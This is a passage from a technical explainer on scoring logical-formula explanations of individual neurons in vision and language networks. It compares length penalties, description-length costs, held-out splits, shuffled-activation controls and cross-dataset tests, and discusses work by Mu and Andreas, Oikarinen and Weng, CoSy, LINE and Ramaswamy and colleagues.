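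### A percentage off for each concept

Mu and Andreas's paper describes no length penalty, but a simple one would multiply the IoU by a fixed factor for each concept after the first:

penalised score = IoU × λ^(length − 1)

The researcher chooses λ (lambda), a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.97, each added concept lowers the score by 3%, so it has to raise the IoU by at least 3.1% to be worth including. With λ = 0.90, it has to raise the IoU by at least 11.1%.

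The table applies this penalty to neuron 106, the sports-ground neuron.

| λ | One concept | Three concepts | Ten concepts | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | 0.049 | 0.121 | 0.169 | ten concepts |
| 0.97 | 0.049 | 0.114 | 0.128 | ten concepts |
| 0.90 | 0.049 | 0.098 | 0.065 | three concepts |
| 0.60 | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.002 | one concept |

As λ falls, the preferred formula switches from ten concepts to three at about 0.953, where λ⁷ equals 0.121/0.169. A formula of intermediate length might score higher than either. If this neuron's formula with an IoU of 0.157 has seven concepts or fewer, it would score higher than all three formulas in the table at λ = 0.97.

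All formulas of the same length get the same discount, so the penalty never changes which of them ranks highest. It only affects the choice between the best single concept, the best pair and so on. A researcher could therefore run an exact search for each length, save the best formulas and try different values of λ afterwards.

The penalty has two advantages over a cap. It lets length vary between neurons, and it removes the need for a maximum length. Because the IoU can't exceed 1, a formula of length n can't have a penalised score above λ^(n−1). For neuron 106 at λ = 0.90, no formula of 24 or more concepts could score higher than the three-concept formula's 0.098, so the search could safely stop at 23 concepts.

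However, someone still has to choose λ, and small changes to it matter. The next table shows the values of λ at which the preferred formula changes for the neurons discussed earlier. It compares only the formulas that Mu and Andreas found with limits of one, three and ten concepts. The longest formula has seven concepts for neuron 28 and ten for each of the other neurons.

| Neuron | Single concept wins if λ is below | Longest formula wins if λ is above |
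|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.841 | 0.999 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.963 |
| 16 | 0.696 | 0.923 |
| 24 | 0.956 | 0.995 |
| 28 | 0.745 | 0.969 |
| 32 | 0.881 | 0.975 |
| 106 | 0.636 | 0.953 |

Between the two values, the three-concept formula scores highest. Lowering λ from 0.97 to 0.95 changes the result for four of the seven neurons. Neurons 3, 28 and 106 go from their longest formula to three concepts, and neuron 24 goes from three concepts to one. The IoU gives no basis for choosing between 0.97 and 0.95, so the penalty rate is arbitrary, as the formula length was before.

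The result can also depend on how the search writes a formula. At λ = 0.95, neuron 28's seven-concept formula has a penalised score of 0.068, below the three-concept formula's 0.073. Without its repeats of "medina" and "kasbah", the same formula has five concepts and scores 0.075, above the three-concept formula. Researchers would need to simplify formulas before penalising them.

Subtracting a fixed amount for each concept would give different results from subtracting a percentage. Neurons 16 and 106 both gain 0.048 in IoU when their formulas grow from three concepts to ten, so a fixed deduction above about 0.007 per concept would favour the shorter formula for both. With a percentage penalty, neuron 16 would keep its longer formula at a higher rate than neuron 106 would, because the same gain is larger relative to its low starting score. Percentage penalties generally allow longer formulas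 for neurons that single concepts describe badly. This might be desirable if such neurons really respond to several things, but it also leaves more room for fitting noise.

IoU and F1 always rank formulas in the same order without a length penalty, but adding one can make their rankings differ. For neuron 106 with λ = 0.956, a ten-concept formula scores higher than a three-concept formula on penalised IoU (0.113 to 0.111) but lower on penalised F1 (0.193 to 0.197). This happens because the penalty acts on the size of the gains as well as their order, and the two scores measure gains on different scales.

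A penalty can also target a particular type of concept instead of the number of concepts. Harth noticed that over half of the labels in three-concept formulas chosen by IoU were scenes. Scenes cover whole images, but neurons usually fire on small parts of an image. Harth's alternative score subtracts some of the overlap that would occur by chance within each image. Suppose a neuron is active in 14 of an image's 49 cells and a formula covers 21. If the formula's cells were placed at random, the expected overlap would be six cells. If the real overlap is seven, it counts as 7 − 0.75 × 6 = 2.5 in the score instead of 7.

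With this score, the share of labels that were scenes fell to about one in seven. But the factor of 0.75 is also a choice. A factor of 1 would give every scene label a score of zero, regardless of the neuron's activations, which Harth considered too harsh.

### Charging in bits

We can use information theory to set the penalty for each concept without choosing λ. Suppose we want to send a neuron's activation mask to someone who already has the images and labels. We can send a formula first, then whatever extra information they need to reconstruct the mask exactly. A good formula reduces this extra information by more than the formula's own length. Under the minimum description length principle, we choose the formula that gives the shortest total message.

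The number of bits needed to encode a formula depends on how many concepts and connectives there are to choose from. Picking one of 1,105 concepts takes log₂(1,105), or about 10.1 bits. Each later concept also needs one of three connectives, so it takes log₂(3 × 1,105), or about 11.7 bits. A three-concept formula takes about 33.5 bits and a ten-concept formula about 115, plus a few bits to encode the length.

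At each step, the search can extend a formula in about 3,315 ways. If each extension had a 1 in 3,315 chance of matching by luck, we would expect about one to match. The penalty of 11.7 bits is the base-2 logarithm of 3,315, so an extension needs stronger evidence when there are more options to try.

Counting bits also captures some of the complexity that length misses. In the language task, naming one of about 4,000 word concepts takes 12 bits. Adding a NEIGHBORS version of each word would double the options and raise this to 13 bits, while spelling out five words joined by OR would take about 66. Similarly, Harth's EXPAND would add one bit per concept instead of none. Bits are harder to count for an open vocabulary, because it has no fixed list of concepts, and a fair count would have to include the concepts that users tried and removed.

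The second part of the message uses short codes for likely outcomes and long codes for unlikely ones. With an ideal code, an outcome with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. If a neuron is active at 0.5% of locations, each active location takes 7.64 bits and each inactive one takes 0.007.

Now suppose we add a concept that covers 10,000 pixels the formula didn't cover before, and the neuron is active at 6% of them. The new rate makes activity in this region less surprising.

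1. Each of the 600 active pixels now costs 4.06 bits instead of 7.64, which saves about 2,151 bits in total.
2. Each of the 9,400 inactive pixels costs about 0.082 bits more, which adds 771 bits.
3. The net saving is about 1,380 bits, far more than the 11.7 bits needed to name the concept.

We would also need a few bits to state the 6% rate, but this hardly affects the comparison.

The table applies the same method to the invented water neuron, which is active at 100 of 20,000 locations. It uses one activity rate for the locations the formula covers and another for the rest, and leaves out the small amount of information needed to state these rates and the formula's length.

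| Formula (invented counts) | IoU | Bits for the formula | Bits for the mask | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no formula | – | 0 | 908 | 908 |
| water | 0.154 | 10 | 733 | 743 |
| water OR river | 0.180 | 22 | 653 | 675 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 0.238 | 33 | 647 | 681 |

"OR river" saves 79 bits, far more than the penalty for adding it. "AND NOT blue" saves only 6 bits, less than its penalty of 11.7, so it isn't worth adding, even though it raises the IoU more than "OR river" does.

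The two measures disagree because they compare blue water with different things. The neuron is active at 5% of the blue locations. Removing these locations improves the IoU, as does removing any group with a rate below about 15%. But 5% is still more than 20 times the rate outside the formula. Grouping blue water with skies and walls loses that information, which cancels most of the benefit of a more accurate formula.

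Penalising length in bits therefore changes what counts as a good fit as well as how heavily length is penalised, so it does more than add a length penalty to IoU. A researcher who wants a formula to mark where a neuron usually fires might still prefer the version that excludes blue.

The penalty would also do little to keep formulas short enough for readers. Makinwa and colleagues' copy of ADE20K has 22,210 images, which gives about 1.09 million activation cells with a 7 × 7 grid per image. If we treated the cells as independent, sending a typical mask without a formula would take about 49,000 bits. An added concept would offset its penalty if it shortened that message by one part in 4,200. Many concepts could do so, and the resulting formula might be too long for anyone to use. Setting a limit to help readers requires evidence about readers, which information theory can't provide.

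### How many observations are there?

The saving of 1,380 bits is correct only if the 10,000 pixels are independent pieces of evidence, and they are not. Suppose they come from 20 photographs, with about 500 pixels each. If we count each photograph as one observation and keep the same rates, the saving falls to 20 × 0.138, or less than 3 bits, which is fewer than the bits needed to specify the concept.

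A rate of 6% in 20 photographs is about one photograph. Even if the neuron had nothing to do with the concept and was active on only 0.5% of all photographs, it would be active on at least one in a set of 20 about 10% of the time. With more than 3,000 possible additions, the search would find many such matches by chance.

Counting photographs may be too strict, because a neuron can respond differently to different parts of an image, but counting pixels is clearly too generous. In Harth's setup, the network produces one activation for each block of 16 × 16 label pixels. Enlarging the activation map turns each activation into about 256 pixels without adding information about the neuron. The 10,000 pixels therefore represent only about 39 activations, which would save about 5 bits, still less than the 11.7 bits needed to specify the concept. Neighbouring activations also aren't fully independent.

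At these rates, the concept would need about 85 independent observations for its saving to offset the penalty for naming it. The dataset might provide them if the concept appeared in a few hundred photographs, but not if it appeared in 20. Anyone designing a principled penalty therefore has to decide what counts as one independent observation before setting the penalty for each concept. In this example, that choice changes the estimated saving by a factor of 500, far more than any reasonable disagreement about the size of the penalty.

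## What does scoring on held-out data catch, and what does it miss?

A length penalty only works if researchers know how many independent observations their data contain. Scoring on held-out data avoids this requirement. Researchers search for a formula on one part of the probing dataset, then score it on a separate part. A concept that entered the formula by coincidence will usually match the neuron poorly on the held-out part and lower the score. But some misleading formulas score just as well there, because both parts come from the same dataset.

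### How to split the data

For a vision neuron, the procedure is as follows.

1. Divide the images at random into a search part and a held-out part.
2. On the search part, find the neuron's activation threshold and the best formula for each maximum length.
3. Apply the same threshold to the held-out part, and calculate each formula's IoU there.
4. Plot both IoUs against the maximum length.

All the pixels of an image must go into the same part of the split. Neighbouring pixels have similar labels and activations, so if one photograph contributed pixels to both parts, the same coincidences would appear in both. In the language task, researchers would split the data by sentence pair. Several pairs in the Stanford corpus can share a premise, so those pairs should also stay together.

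As the length limit rises, the best score on the data used to search for formulas can't fall, but the held-out score can. If both scores rise, the added concepts describe something that recurs in new data, but if only the search score rises, they are probably coincidences.

Researchers who use the held-out curve to choose a formula length need a third, separate part of the data for the final score. Otherwise they report the best of several held-out scores, which is likely to be slightly too high.

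Mu and Andreas describe only one probing dataset for each task, and use it for both the search and the score. The network wasn't trained on their 10,000 sentence pairs, but the search used those pairs to choose formulas. La Rosa and colleagues follow the same setup. Neither paper plots held-out IoU against formula length, so we don't know how much of the 68% rise in vision scores, or of the rise in language scores that continued past 30 concepts, would remain on new data.

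### How rare words can raise the score by chance

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. A neuron fires on 500 of 10,000 sentence pairs, and a short formula is true of 66 of those 500 pairs and 50 others. Its IoU is 66/550, or 0.12.

Suppose the vocabulary includes 1,000 rare words that are unrelated to the neuron, and each occurs in eight pairs. The neuron fires on 5% of all pairs, so most of these words have no hits. But each word has a 5.7% chance of at least two hits, so we would expect about 57 such words.

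A word with two hits and six extras has a ratio of 0.333, which is above the current IoU, so adding it with OR raises the score. The table shows what happens as the search adds more of these words, assuming that no two of them occur in the same pair and none occurs in a pair that the formula already covers. The last column gives the expected IoU on another 10,000 pairs, where the neuron fires on only about 5% of each word's occurrences.

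| Rare words added | IoU on the searched pairs | Expected IoU on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 10 | 0.141 | 0.112 |
| 20 | 0.158 | 0.105 |
| 40 | 0.185 | 0.096 |

In the search, 20 words add 40 hits and 120 extras, for a score of 106/670, or 0.158. On the held-out pairs, the same words add about 8 hits and 152 extras, for a score of 74/702, or 0.105. The short formula still scores 0.12 there because we assumed it describes something real.

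Chance variation could easily move either held-out score by 0.01. The difference between them varies less, by about 0.005, because both scores come from the same pairs. A drop of 0.015 would therefore be fairly clear even for one neuron, and clearer if averaged over many neurons.

Splitting the data also makes the search less reliable. If we gave the search only half of the 10,000 pairs, each rare word would occur about four times instead of eight. One hit in four gives the same ratio as two in eight, and about 185 of the 1,000 words would have at least one hit. More than three times as many words would therefore look useful by chance.

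Cross-validation reduces this drawback. Researchers divide the data into, say, five parts, search for a formula on four and score it on the fifth, then repeat until each part has been held out. This gives five formulas per neuron, and a concept that appears in only one of them is more likely to be a coincidence than one that appears in all five.

Rare scenes can cause the same problem in vision. Suppose a scene label has five photographs, and the neuron is active on half the pixels of one of them and on none of the others. Then 10% of the scene's pixels are hits, so adding the scene to the formula would raise an IoU of 0.099. Held-out data may not expose this coincidence. If researchers hold out a fifth of the images at random, about a third of such scenes will have no photograph in the held-out part. Adding one of those scenes won't change the held-out score.

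### Shuffling the neuron's activity

Another test estimates how high the search would score if the neuron were unrelated to the concepts. Researchers randomly reassign the neuron's activations to sentence pairs, run the same search, and record the best IoU at each length. After many shuffles, they subtract the average from the neuron's real score. In vision, they would move whole activation maps between images so each map keeps its shape.

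A shuffled neuron fires as often as the real one, so the test accounts for the high scores that broad labels can reach by chance. Untrained networks can serve a similar purpose, but their neurons may fire at different rates from the neuron being studied.

Subtracting a chance score can still favour a formula that is too long. In the invented example, a concept that is true of every pair would have an IoU of 0.05 with the shuffled neuron, and twenty rare words with two hits each would reach 40/620, or 0.065. If we take these as the chance scores for the short and long formulas, subtracting them leaves about 0.07 for the short one and 0.09 for the long one. The long formula still looks better, although it does worse on new data.

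This happens because the chance score rises by only 0.015 between the two lengths, while the rare words raise the real formula's score by 0.038. On the shuffled data, the rare words replace the broad concept instead of adding to it.

We can fix this by keeping the short formula's 66 hits and moving the neuron's other 434 firings to random pairs outside the formula. Dozens of rare words would again have two or more hits, and adding 20 of them to the formula would again raise the IoU from 0.12 to 0.158. The whole gain is no more than we would expect by chance.

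With La Rosa and colleagues' two-minute search, 100 shuffles would take a little over three hours per neuron, which is feasible for a sample of neurons.

The idea resembles control tasks for probes, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal representations. In a control task, they give each word a random label and train the probe to predict that label instead. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels, its success on the real property is weak evidence that the network represents that property.

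Mu and Andreas cite Hewitt and Liang's paper and say that studying single neurons has the advantage of avoiding the debate about how complex a probe should be. But searching billions of formulas raises the same problem, with formula length in place of probe complexity.

### How related methods use held-out data

Some methods for linking neurons to concepts split their data, although they don't produce logical formulas. In *Net2Vec* (2018), Fong and Vedaldi started from a concept and looked for the neuron that marks it best, the reverse of Network Dissection. They chose the neuron with the highest IoU on training images from Broden and reported its IoU on validation images. They note that Network Dissection doesn't split its data this way.

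The split isn't complete, because each neuron's activation threshold comes from all the images, including the held-out ones. This probably matters little, since the threshold is a single number per neuron and doesn't depend on the labels. Eight scene concepts had no validation images and had to be dropped, so some of Broden's labels are too rare to test this way.

Fong and Vedaldi also trained weighted combinations of neurons to mark each concept, and varied how many neurons a combination could use. For materials and object parts, performance peaked at eight neurons and then fell. The peak came at 16 neurons for objects and 128 for colours. Overfitting could explain the fall, but it may not be the only cause, because they trained the weights to minimise an error measure other than IoU.

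In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) used held-out data to decide how many concepts an explanation should have. They describe a neuron by a weighted sum of concepts, such as "2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled", which predicts how active the neuron will be on a whole image. They split the probing images at random into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

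1. Fit a model on the training images that gives most concepts a weight of zero.
2. Take the ten remaining concepts with the highest weights, and try adding each one to the explanation.
3. Keep the one that gives the highest correlation with the neuron's activations on the validation images, if it raises the correlation by at least 0.02.
4. Repeat until no concept meets that condition or the explanation has ten concepts.

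For the final score, Oikarinen and Weng used SigLIP, a separate model that rates how well text matches an image, to estimate whether each concept was present in the test images. They then correlated the activations that the explanation predicted with the neuron's real activations.

The average number of concepts per explanation ranged from 1.5 in one vision transformer to 7.6 in a VGG-16, an older image classifier. Like the stopping rule based on Detection Accuracy, this method lets explanation length vary between neurons, but each added concept has to improve predictions on images that weren't used to fit its weight. The researcher still has to choose the minimum gain, here 0.02, and a lower value would allow longer explanations.

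They also tried keeping the four or five concepts with the highest weights instead of using the stopping rule. The table shows the average test correlations for neurons in the last block of a ResNet-50. The concepts came from the dataset's labels or from a smaller SigLIP model.

| Number of concepts | Dataset labels | SigLIP labels |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 0.296 | 0.355 |
| Five | 0.314 | 0.377 |
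| Chosen by the stopping rule | 0.292 (average of 4.4 concepts) | 0.377 (average of 4.7 concepts) |

The fifth concept raises the test correlation by about 6% with either set of labels, so it captures something that carries over to new images. This is evidence that longer explanations can be better, but only for the step from four concepts to five. It also comes from weighted sums fitted to all of a neuron's activations, while Mu and Andreas fitted their vision formulas to the top 0.5%.

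The stopping rule doesn't clearly improve accuracy. With dataset labels, it did slightly worse than always using four concepts, despite using more concepts on average. Oikarinen and Weng prefer it because it gives simple neurons short explanations and complex neurons longer ones.

### Testing explanations on generated images

Researchers can also test an explanation on newly generated images. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) gives the text of each explanation to an image generator and compares the neuron's activations on the resulting images with its activations on ordinary photographs. One of its two scores is the AUC, which measures how well those activations separate the generated images from the photographs.

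The method was checked on output neurons, whose correct labels are known. With 50 generated images per label, the correct labels had average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, and random labels had average AUCs of 0.44 to 0.49, close to chance.

Testing on generated images suits rare concepts. If the probing dataset has only five photographs of a scene, the test can use 50 generated images of it, and a coincidence in the original five is unlikely to recur in the generated images. But Kopf and colleagues didn't test long formulas. Their main comparison limits INVERT, the method of Bykov and colleagues, to one concept and leaves out Mu and Andreas's method.

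CoSy would have to be adapted to score long formulas. For "boxing ring OR corral OR bleachers", researchers could generate an equal number of images of each place. The formula's AUC would then be an average of the separate AUCs, as with INVERT on ImageNet, so CoSy would favour short explanations even when the longer list is correct.

The separate AUCs would be more useful than the average because, if the neuron responded to boxing rings and corrals but not to bleachers, researchers could remove "bleachers" from the formula. Testing "AND NOT blue" would take two sets of images, one of blue water and one of water in other colours.

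In *LINE* (2026), Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues use generated images in the search as well. A language model suggests a concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on them is the concept's score. The language model uses the scores so far to suggest another concept, and this repeats ten times. A final step tries a more general concept that sums up the best ones. For one neuron, the search moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting".

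LINE had an average AUC of 0.95 in the CoSy test across six networks, the highest of the four methods compared. But its search uses Stable Diffusion XL, the same generator that Kopf and colleagues used in their experiments. If the generator tends to add a particular background to pictures of some concept, and the neuron responds to that background, the concept could score well in both the search and the test because of the background, even though the test uses new images.

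Zaigrajew and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each neuron's activations and how well its label matched each image, as judged by SigLIP. LINE led on both measures in four of the six networks. In the two networks trained on Places365, a rival method called Describe-and-Dissect had the higher correlation despite a lower AUC:

| Network | AUC: LINE, rival | Correlation: LINE, rival |
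|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.93, 0.85 | 0.051, 0.064 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.94, 0.84 | 0.036, 0.057 |

The correlations are low and vary widely between neurons, so these results don't establish that the rival method's labels are better. But they do show that a label can have an AUC near 1 on generated images and still predict very little of a neuron's activity. LINE also returns a single concept, so its results don't show how logical formulas of different lengths would perform.

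### Mistakes that survive a random split

Scoring on a random held-out split catches coincidences that occur in only one part of the data, but it misses patterns that are misleading throughout the dataset. Suppose the neuron labeled "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" actually responds to plants at the water's edge. If most of the dataset's green and brown water has plants beside it, both parts will show the same pattern and the held-out IoU will stay high. A photograph of a murky swimming pool with no plants would distinguish the two explanations, but the dataset may not contain one.

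Lists of fragments keep their scores on held-out data for a similar reason. The formula for the vertical-rails neuron would probably still score well there, because the objects it lists have rails in both parts of the data.

Exclusions that the full dataset doesn't test, such as the one for ball pits in dining rooms, also remain untested after a split.

Scoring on held-out data can also miss errors in the labels. If annotators always confuse two objects, they will confuse them in both parts of the data. Oikarinen and Weng warn of this problem when models supply the labels, because an explanation can rely on a concept that one model mislabels and still score well if the model used for testing mislabels it in the same way. When they replaced the SigLIP model used for testing with one from a different family, the average correlation for their SigLIP explanations of the ResNet-50 fell from 0.377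 to 0.296. For explanations based on dataset labels, it fell from 0.292 to 0.255. They attribute part of the fall to the replacement model being weaker, but the larger drop for the SigLIP explanations suggests that testing them with a related model had raised their score.

Held-out IoU also rewards adding loosely related concepts with OR. At an IoU of 0.12, adding a concept raises the score if the neuron fires on more than about 11% of the inputs the concept newly covers. A concept with a true rate of 15% would pass this test on any amount of new data. Held-out data can confirm that rate, but it can't show whether the concept is worth a reader's attention.

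### What a different dataset reveals

Testing on a different dataset can expose some of the patterns that a random split leaves in place. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, labelled neurons in the same ResNet-18 with two parts of Broden, ADE20K (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). They used Network Dissection, which gave each neuron one concept from each dataset.

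Of the 123 neurons they compared, 60 got very different labels. The table shows five of the neurons they list.

| Neuron | Best label in ADE20K | IoU | Best label in Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 435 | runway | 0.071 | airplane | 0.189 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV | 0.086 |

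All ten scores are above Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04. For neuron 239, scoring on a random held-out split of ADE20K would probably support the label "pool table", and scoring on one of Pascal would probably support "horse". Someone who used only one dataset would have no reason to doubt the label.

Neuron 435 illustrates a stable co-occurrence. Runways and airplanes often appear together, so the neuron could respond to either or both. Ramaswamy and colleagues count these two labels as similar, but they would lead to different predictions for a photograph of an airplane in flight.

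For the neurons with very different labels, Ramaswamy and colleagues report that the label from one dataset usually scored below 0.04 on the other. This suggests that these neurons don't simply respond to several things. The researchers suspect that the labels differ because the datasets have different contents. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20K's.

Splitting the data didn't prevent similar disagreements between datasets when they explained the network's outputs instead of its neurons. They split each dataset into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and fitted a weighted sum of concepts with a penalty that favoured fewer concepts. For the scene "hockey arena", the highest-weighted concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20K, but plaything and road with Pascal.

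They recommend probing a network with images that resemble its training data. This would make the labels more relevant to how the network normally behaves, but the probing data could then share misleading patterns with the training data. Checking against a second, different dataset would help reveal such patterns.

The two datasets also don't label the same set of things, which may explain part of the disagreement. La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that the specific labels their method returns depend on the dataset, but they found that their general conclusions about activation ranges held when they changed datasets.

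These comparisons don't show whether longer formulas transfer worse than shorter ones. To test this, researchers could search for formulas on ADE20K using only concepts that Pascal also labels, then score the best formulas of one, three and ten concepts on Pascal. Exclusions would probably transfer worst, because how much "AND NOT blue" raises a score depends on how often blue water appears in the dataset and what surrounds it.
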